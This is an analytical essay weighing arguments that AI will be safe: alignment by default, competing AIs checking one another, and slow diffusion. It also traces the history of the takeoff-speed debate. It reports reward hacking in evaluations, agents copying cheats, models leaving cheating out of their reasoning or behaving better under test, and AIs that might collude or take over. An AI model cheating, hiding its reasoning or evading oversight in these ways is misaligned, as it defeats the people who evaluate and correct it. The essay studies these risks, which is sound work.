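| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

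The exact figures are uncertain (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the highest and lowest is far too wide to be due to chance.

All large developers pretrain on much the same human writing, so if that writing mostly determined a model's character, their models should have similar characters. But the worst model cheats nearly eighty times as often as the best, and even models from a single company differ widely. Most of the difference must come from what developers do after pretraining, or from how carefully they do it.

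Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), which covers exercises where models had to break into simulated computer systems while keeping to set rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI inferred that the details of training matter a great deal. The spread was much narrower than in Gray Swan's test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But all five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also did best in Gray Swan's test, so the narrow range is weak evidence about other developers.

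These results count against a strong version of alignment by default, in which human text is enough by itself. They count much less against the version agarriga defends, in which developers still have minor problems to fix but already have the tools to fix them. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 without a breakthrough. Cheating at a task is also very different from wanting to take over the world. A model can have a bad habit from reinforcement learning and otherwise harmless aims.

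The claim about an attractor is harder to defend. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so once they had seen a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which makes the results hard to explain as agarriga explains the insider trading, by supposing that the agents took acceptance as a sign of what people wanted. The effect also lasted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those that had not. If good behavior is an attractor for these models, these results suggest it is not a very strong one.

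Training may also settle on a bad character instead of a good one. agarriga recounts Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat in training were less misaligned in other ways if developers told them the cheating was allowed. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against the rules comes to treat itself as a bad character, and then behaves like one elsewhere. This supports the idea that training selects among characters from human text, but those characters include many villains, and a training mistake can select one of them.

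Finally, agarriga argues that today's models would reveal bad aims if they had them, because they write out their reasoning and are not yet capable enough to keep a scheme out of it. Nobody has seen them scheme to take over the world, agarriga adds, although their training data includes the idea. AISI's results weaken this inference. Models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning, and when AISI asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The lack of observed takeover schemes is therefore weaker evidence of good aims than it seems, especially since a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test.

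### A new kind of AI, or a fast takeoff

Byrnes proposed that Pope and Belrose should agree in advance to disavow their essay if developers train the most powerful AI in a meaningfully different way from today's language models. He said they could still argue that such an AI is easy to control, but they would need a new argument. He also said that if future AI does resemble language models, many of their optimistic claims seem fairly plausible to him.

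Belrose is partly right that the case doesn't depend on language models. Gradient descent works on many kinds of network, and developers can copy any software. Belrose expects people to be able to update even a brain-like AI directly. So the claims about adjusting networks and repeating experiments would in principle still hold for a different kind of AI, though the second would be weaker for a system that never stops learning. But the claim that AI learns values early would not hold if the new AI learned little from people.

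Without the support of human data, a different argument remains. Developers can use gradient descent to move a network toward whatever they measure, and experiments to see how it behaves in the situations they try. Neither gives the AI a good aim unless someone has expressed one in the training tasks and can tell whether the AI has adopted it. For language models, human text provides part of this in advance, which is why people speak of alignment by default. Without that text, developers would still have better tools than any parent or animal trainer, but they would have to get the aims right themselves, and an estimate of 1% risk would need a separate defence.

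Even with language models, tools help only if people use them. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if someone found an easy technical solution tomorrow, because some people will build AI with strong ambitions of its own anyway. They may want to win a war or make money, think it wrong to create minds that only serve, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Gray Swan's results illustrate a mild form of the problem. Methods exist that keep cheating below 1%, but several companies have released models that cheat in a large share of runs.

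A fast takeoff weakens this argument less than it weakens the argument from learning. Pope's claim about order does not depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If an AI acquires good aims before the takeoff begins, and keeps them, it does not matter whether the AI then takes two months or ten years to become far more capable than people. Gradient descent does not require years of public use either, and developers can run many experiments at once. A fast takeoff would mainly prevent them from running long tests, which matter most for an AI that keeps learning.

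Takeoff speed matters for the condition that the AI keeps its aims. During a takeoff, AI systems would go through a great deal of new training, much of it probably by reinforcement, and would help design their successors. *Some quick thoughts* objects that gradient descent need not preserve earlier values as it makes a system more capable, because a smarter system can score well with a wider range of goals. Pope and Belrose expect a moral AI to guard against such changes to its values, and it might. People could check whether it was succeeding in a slow takeoff, but would mostly have to trust it in a fast one.

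## The argument that many competing AIs will keep one another in check

The arguments from learning and from human data are about giving AI good aims, but the argument from mutual checks does not require every AI to have them. Its proponents accept that some AIs will have bad aims, but expect any AI that tries to seize control to face many others of similar strength, whose owners will want to detect and resist the attempt.

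### Competitors, police and air filters

The economist Robin Hanson bases the argument on economic history. New ventures and inventions have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy, and Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk Again*, expects this to continue even if AI makes the economy double every few months instead of every fifteen years. An AI that escapes its owners' control would then harm only a small part of a large world, like a manager who steals from shareholders. Managers already take some of what belongs to owners and customers, and competition limits how much. Hanson thinks people could still have a rich and growing future if AIs took two or four times as much.

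A takeover would require a single venture to grow from almost nothing to more than the rest of the world combined, including all the other AIs. The venture would have to keep its crucial innovation to itself throughout and manage a suddenly enormous organization well. Its AI would also need plans of its own that earlier tests had missed. Hanson accepts that this is possible but finds it very unlike anything in history. Farming and industry may each have begun with one innovation, but large parts of the world then grew together.

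Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). If an AI goes rogue, he said, it will be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He expects many groups to progress gradually from systems about as clever as a cat, and some of them to build AI that people can control. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, because researchers change jobs and because knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. His example is that others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, within three months.

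LeCun told The Hub (2023) that good people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. He later predicted that a propagandist's AI would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. But a spam filter is useful even if it misses one message in a hundred, while a defence against takeover may have to work every time.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has worked out the defence in more detail. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put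 sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to isolate could cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity could cut it by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A person with measles infects perhaps 15 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences each case would cause less than one new case on average, and the outbreak would die out. The multiplication assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. But even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose and might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure.

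He adds three preconditions. The AI must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or influence public opinion so strongly that nobody tries to defend themselves. On hacking, he thinks software will eventually favour the defender, because developers with a good enough bug-finding AI can find the flaws before they release the code. But until such tools are widely available, an attacker who has the only one will find plenty of flaws.

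In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences in advance, and asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Kokotajlo thinks that attack generally beats defence with AI. If so, competing AIs of equal strength may still be unable to protect anyone.

Even if defence is feasible, the argument needs four premises:

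1. No developer gets far ahead of the others.
2. The AIs do not fail in the same way at the same time.
3. The AIs do not side with one another against people.
4. People keep a stake in the balance of power, so that a stalemate among AIs protects them too.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two companies' AIs improve along the same path, with one company three months ahead. Capability is not really a single quantity, but we can treat it here as the amount of useful research an AI does in a day on a fixed number of chips. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is better by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2^3, or 8. With a six-month lead, the factors would be about 1.41 and 64. A defender might well hold off an attacker with a fifth more capability, but probably not one with eight times as much.

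LeCun's example of AlphaGo is therefore reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. If capability doubled every month, rivals would have to catch up within about a week to keep the leader from being more than 1.19 times as capable as they are.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how large a lead would let one AI defeat the others. Kokotajlo fears that defenders who were six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of something they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the front, but at least one of them would also need an AI with good aims, and he expects the extra work this requires to set a company back more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay seems fine, since building physical infrastructure takes years and so would a takeover. Each may be right about a different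 kind of attack. Defenders have time to catch up with an attacker who needs factories and robots, but much less time if the attacker needs only hacking and persuasion.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A group has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources would let it take over the world, whether or not it chooses to. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that someone could gain this advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world in the industrial era, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold on to one for a few years.

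Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this last step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of ideas that rivals lack with the time they need to catch up. He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the front car stays three seconds ahead. If a strong wind, representing public discoveries, provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes the other car just as hard, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. A lead measured in years is therefore very hard to keep when most progress is public, and Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument was wrong.

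His correction also applies to the example of the two companies. The factor is 8 only if the lead is still three months when capability is doubling monthly, which we would expect if both companies worked in secret. If most discoveries were public, the lead might shrink to about a week, and the factor would stay near 1.19. So the premise that nobody gets far ahead depends on how much the companies keep secret as well as on how fast capability grows.

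Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken it over.

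Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a worst case in which whoever discovers some "magic leap" uses it to find all the other improvements first. He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely, and favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow the riskiest progress. He sees the balance of power as partly something people have to create.

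### How close the competitors are

Leading companies' models have sometimes been very close in ability. At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard.

Open-weight models matter more for defence by people outside those companies, because anyone can download and run them. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released its first preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

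In mid-2025, Buterin wrote that the length of task an AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, an AI four months ahead of its rivals could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as they could, a lead that seems small enough for the rivals to put up a serious defence.

But a comparison of released models leaves out the stronger ones that companies haven't released. OpenAI's Olympiad model was experimental, and the company said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for months. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model that seems to be four months behind is really seven months behind the company's best. The company can also use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access to it, and this kind of secrecy keeps a lead from shrinking. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo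 guesses that an exciting breakthrough at one company will probably appear in a product, either its own or a rival's, about six months later. He thinks this delay matters little at present, but would be unacceptable once a company had fully automated AI research.

### A handful of minds

Even a close race may involve very few independent AIs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He counts this as about ten minds deciding almost everything, because copies have the same values.

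Suppose there are ten such AIs, each with a 10% chance of secretly having bad aims. If the chances are independent, the probability that more than half of them have bad aims is only about 1 in 7,000. But if all ten developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that the method gives every AI bad aims, adding another thousand companies that use it would not reduce that chance.

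Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Buterin's reply. He argued that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, and that the AIs that failed would be the same ones people relied on to invent defences. They could simply do that work badly. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports LeCun's complaint that the AI industry is a monoculture in which every laboratory poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks. He meant that none of them will reach human-level AI this way, but this uniformity would also make his AI police more likely to share the faults of the AI they were supposed to stop.

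Tests of current models give some evidence on both sides. Gray Swan measured cheating rates that differ widely between models, but in Vaid's experiments agents often began cheating after they saw a teammate do it. AIs that start with different faults may therefore acquire one another's.

Davidson suggested a way to catch AIs that hold back good defences. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, have human experts draw up their own list, and be suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He said that AI companies already neglect many things that outside experts would recommend, and nobody treats that as proof of bad intentions. Davidson thought the method might still help, but admitted that companies probably would not go to so much trouble.

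### Whether the AIs would side with people

AIs with quite different aims could still cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Similarly, the balance of power between Russia, Prussia and Austria did not protect Poland, which they divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795, partly to preserve that balance.

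Another commenter thought that an AI might do better by allying with people. If three AIs split everything equally, each would get a third, but one that helped people defeat the other two might get 80%. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden also doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

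Hanson is more hopeful. According to *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so escape competition. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that violent seizures of property are hard to coordinate, and that whoever starts one should fear becoming a victim of the next. But he acknowledges that a coalition of AIs and their allies might attempt one if it thought it had enough force, and that most humans might then die.

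Fear of being the next victim gives parties who cannot trust one another a good reason for restraint. AIs might have less reason for this fear than human conspirators if they could inspect one another's programs and make unbreakable agreements. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be able to coordinate in ways that humans cannot take part in.

### Keeping a stake

Even if the AIs stay evenly matched and never conspire, people could still gradually lose their influence. Hanson thinks AIs' wealth might grow faster than humans' wealth, because AIs may be more patient or more productive, and because distant owners cannot always see what an AI is doing with their property.

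For example, suppose people begin with 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while AIs' wealth grows by 50%. After 13 years, people are nearly twice as rich as when they started, but they own slightly less than half of everything.

Hanson thinks people could live well in such a world, even if they no longer ran it, as long as they owned enough assets. He suggests insurance, backed by a global portfolio of assets, that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. This would work only if the law continued to protect human owners. Kokotajlo points out that even dictators have needed people for their armies and factories, whereas someone who controlled all the AIs would not need people at all. Human property would then be safe only if those in control of the AIs, or the AIs themselves, chose to respect it.

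### What a gradual takeoff secures

A gradual takeoff mainly supports the premise that no developer gets far ahead, because each month of lead matters less and rivals have more time to copy discoveries and install defences. Even so, a company that did much of the research in secret could gain a dangerous lead. In a fast takeoff, rivals could in principle keep up with one another by sharing discoveries within days, but companies in a race have little reason to share.

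This premise does not require future AI to resemble today's language models, and LeCun expects a different design to replace them. But if one company discovered that design and kept it secret, it might gain a lead that his AI police could not overcome.

A gradual takeoff gives much less support to the premise that AIs will not fail together. If every developer used the same training method, their AIs could all have the same fault even after ten years of steady progress. The extra time would help only if the fault became visible early enough for someone to correct it. Collusion poses a similar problem, because people could watch AIs report on one another for years without learning what the AIs would do once they were strong enough to win.

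Slow progress also does not guarantee people a stake in the balance of power. In the example of the two growth rates, people lost their majority over 13 years of smooth growth without any AI seizing anything.

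## The argument that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

How quickly AI gains wealth and influence depends partly on how quickly people put it to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organizations had to work out how to use them. They expect the same of AI, and present this as their median outcome without giving it a probability.

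### Four stages and what slows them

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in a set of slides with the same title. Large language models are a new method, and a code editor with built-in AI is a product based on that method. Early adoption begins when individuals learn to make simple apps with AI. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organizations change how they do things. The example is extreme personalization, which might mean that everyone has their own software.

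Each stage has a different obstacle. New methods depend on hardware and on researchers' willingness to abandon popular ideas; the field neglected neural networks for decades. Products have to be reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and companies could expand the practice only gradually. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, or even every firm.

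Early adoption is slow because people have habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to making those hours about 25% more productive.

Adaptation can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently.

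Concern for safety slows AI's spread further where mistakes could seriously harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The health software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it worked best on cases that doctors had already recognized.

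### From slow diffusion to safety

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms both come mainly from deployment, not development. If so, a dangerous system in a laboratory does little damage until someone gives it something important to do, and they think organizations will demand a good record first. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and its developers will redesign it before anyone trusts it to run a factory.

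This works for faults that appear in minor jobs. It would work less well for an AI that behaved well in minor jobs so that it would be trusted with major ones, where it could do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help developers detect it as well as help AI deceive. They may be right, but this part of their case depends on the visible-failure premise as much as the argument from learning does.

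The argument also treats power as something that people grant to AI. An AI that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to wait for them to adopt it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without needing anyone at the company to put them in charge of anything.

Slow diffusion does not solve that problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor address with a separate argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish their economic argument, that more capable AI will not by itself overcome the barriers to diffusion, from their safety argument, that people can keep AI under control without aligning it. They say the two barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other.

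But they make an exception for a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This exception is large, because anyone who thinks AI could become far more capable than people assisted by AI has a reason to doubt both arguments at once.

### Why faster research need not mean faster change

The economic argument plausibly does not depend on how fast AI research goes. Its authors say it applies even if progress in methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". Suppose a new way of diagnosing disease takes two years to invent and three years to turn into a dependable product. Doctors then need five years to learn to use it well, and hospitals then need twenty to reorganize around it, for a total of thirty years. If AI made the invention instantaneous, the process would still take twenty-eight years. If AI also made product development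 instantaneous, it would take twenty-five.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI might redesign itself very quickly, but many of the limits on what it can do are external, and a better design would not remove them. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however capable the drug's designer is. Societies also restrict experiments on people and institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should continue to.

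The argument is also meant to cover everything that people call AI, not just language models, and similar technologies under other names. So it seems to depend less than the other three replies on the gradual-gain and representativeness premises.

The expectation that AI will take decades to spread comes largely from experience with earlier tools, although the logic of the argument does not require future AI to resemble them. People had to install electric motors, personal computers and sepsis predictors, learn how they worked and arrange other work around them. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does would require much less of this.

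### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 an untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and after they restored it, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

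The group also argues that people can use chatbots without going through the institutions that slowed the spread of earlier AI. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay for the software, hire people to install it and train the staff. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan can type it into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

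Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but some used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys' figures are so far apart that the researchers must have counted different things or asked very different doctors. Neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of what the AI wrote.

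In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the point about boldness by arguing that bold companies may not last. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, it is fairly clear which company is responsible, but researchers still disagree about how much harm a recommendation algorithm does. Grok's quick return suggests that chatbots are closer to social media in this respect.

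How much the boldest adopter matters also depends on which harm we are worried about. Suppose that 99 companies out of 100 take thirty years to let AI make important decisions, and the other takes a month. The economy as a whole will change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if a single company's AI could cause a catastrophe, the caution of the other 99 would not prevent it.

The AI Futures Project argues that adoption by AI laboratories, governments and the military matters most. In a survey it cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The case for slow diffusion has a gap on the military, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

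AI laboratories are the hardest case for this argument. They face little regulation, their staff are extremely good at using AI, and they already use their newest models to speed up their own research. In the example of the thirty-year diagnosis, twenty-eight years came after the invention. A laboratory that invents a better method for AI research can skip nearly all of that delay, because the people who need to adopt the method are the ones who invented it. They can then use it to find the next method.

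### How much data AI needs

The group's other main objection is to the speed limit on products. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The AI Futures Project concludes that self-driving cars took so long because today's AI learns inefficiently from data. It sees no reason why AI should stay that inefficient, or why human efficiency should be the limit. A better learner might learn a great deal about people and institutions from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

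This seems to be a good objection to the limit on products, but a weaker one to the limit on adaptation. An AI that learned as quickly as a teenager would need far less practice on the road. It might also need fewer drug trials, but a five-year trial would still take five years, and a hospital would not reorganize any sooner. The AI Futures Project replies that laboratories could use superintelligence to overcome such bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Perhaps they could, but this reply assumes the kind of superintelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor think is incoherent or impossible, so it will not persuade anyone who agrees with them.

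The outside limits barely apply to some dangerous abilities. An AI can practise hacking on test computers, where it can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. In this respect hacking is more like chess than driving, so AI might become very good at it without decades of experience in the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the group mostly talks past them in its response, because the questions it treats as cruxes are not cruxes for them. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. One crux for the AI Futures Project is whether recursive self-improvement will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is not a crux for them, because they expect the outside limits to hold either way. They also believe researchers are nowhere close to achieving such self-improvement.

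This is a fair reply about jobs and economic growth, but it is less convincing about catastrophe, because an AI might become dangerous inside a laboratory before most of the outside limits applied to it. In a footnote to the same guide, the two also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They may mean that achieving it would change their minds only slightly, but if it would change them substantially, recursive self-improvement is a crux for them after all.

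### Adoption and employment in 2026

The two sides disagree about the present almost as much as about the future. The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users is how much they will pay for it, and in 2025 it found that this amount was growing historically fast. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust counts of users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of users, since few people keep paying for something they don't use. But it doesn't show whether they use AI to edit emails or to run a power station.

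*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reported in May that US economic growth was average and unemployment was still below 5%, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. Thompson thinks the normal-technology view fits much of this evidence, and treats recursive self-improvement as the main way that view could turn out to be wrong.

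Software is a better test than the whole economy because AI is especially good at it and few regulations limit AI's use there. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities reach a certain threshold. They infer that most other professions are even better protected from layoffs because they have more rules.

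Another post by Willison (2026) describes how coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, spread rapidly at OpenAI in 2026 and reshaped its researchers' daily work. So adoption can be very fast in a field where employment holds up. The employment figures can reassure someone worried about jobs, but how quickly the researchers began to rely on their agents matters more to someone worried about a laboratory losing control of its AI.

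The national figures also cannot settle the dispute, because both sides predicted average growth in 2026. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team. They agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the world of 2025.

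Both sides also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that AI's mathematical results of 2026 have already put in serious doubt. Its failure would not directly favour either side, but it would suggest that capability is rising faster than even the people who expected rapid progress thought in 2025. That would make it more urgent to work out whether AI would still spread slowly if it improved rapidly.

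### Fast methods and fast takeoff

The Asterisk statement says that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without admitting that their argument assumes slow progress. They think strong AGI will require long experience of the real world, which will limit how fast it can arrive, and that nobody will create it in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. So they present its slow arrival as a conclusion from the outside limits, whereas proponents of the argument from learning must assume gradual progress from the start.

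The difference matters less if the gradual-gain premise is false. If strong AGI arrived and came into wide use within a few years, the outside limits would have proved weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. Their argument would then fail because its central claim was false, even though they never assumed that progress would be slow.

A fast takeoff would be a problem even if the outside limits held for a while. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They write that they do not know what comes after it and see no need to look further ahead because they "reject" fast takeoff. If takeoff is gradual, that world might last for decades, and people would have time to prepare for the next one. If takeoff is fast, it might last only months, and the limits would protect people only briefly even if everything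 Narayanan and Kapoor say about that world is true.

They allowed more for this possibility in 2026. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a summary of a July talk to machine learning researchers, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

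In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. But they also say society needs evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the pace of diffusion.

The case for slow diffusion does not depend on how fast researchers improve AI's methods, as long as AI has to work through people and institutions to have large effects. The argument is therefore quite a strong reason to expect gradual changes in employment and growth. It does not apply to a fast takeoff, because an AI far beyond human ability might be able to gain power through hacking, persuasion, or its position inside a laboratory, without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Ruling this out requires either the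 premise that superintelligence is impossible or a separate argument that people could control it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

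## How takeoff speed became the main point of dispute in AI risk debates

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, taking a side in a dispute that began well before today's language models. People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2008 about whether the dangerous period will last hours or decades, and many of them think the answer determines what anyone can do about the danger.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

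In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would advance, in front of thousands of blog readers. Scott Alexander later described that debate and its successors in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. In the industrial revolution, gears led to steam engines and then railways, and the world changed over decades, with no single day on which it industrialized. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own abilities would make it vastly superhuman. This might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

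Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be human brains copied into computers, while Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites its own code. One participant in a later discussion suspected that the two disagreed less about whether takeoff would last months or years than about whether human-level AI will be a distinct product invented at a particular time and place. A single invention would give takeoff an obvious starting point, but thousands of separate improvements by different firms might not.

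The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the debate's terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers used the same terms differently. The takeoff that Christiano called slow in 2018 would take years, so Bostrom would have called it moderate.

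### Christiano's essay of 2018

Christiano became the main defender of gradual takeoff with his essay "Takeoff speeds", which introduced the economic test based on doublings of world output. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He expected world output to grow by perhaps 50% a year before it grew by 100% a year, with years between the two.

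Christiano wrote that he and his opponents disagreed mostly about what happens before powerful AI arrives, not about what it could do afterwards. He imagined people dealing with superintelligence in a world that had already gone crazy, while his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Human evolution is an awkward precedent for Christiano's view. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI is similar, developers might enlarge their models many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that can conquer the world.

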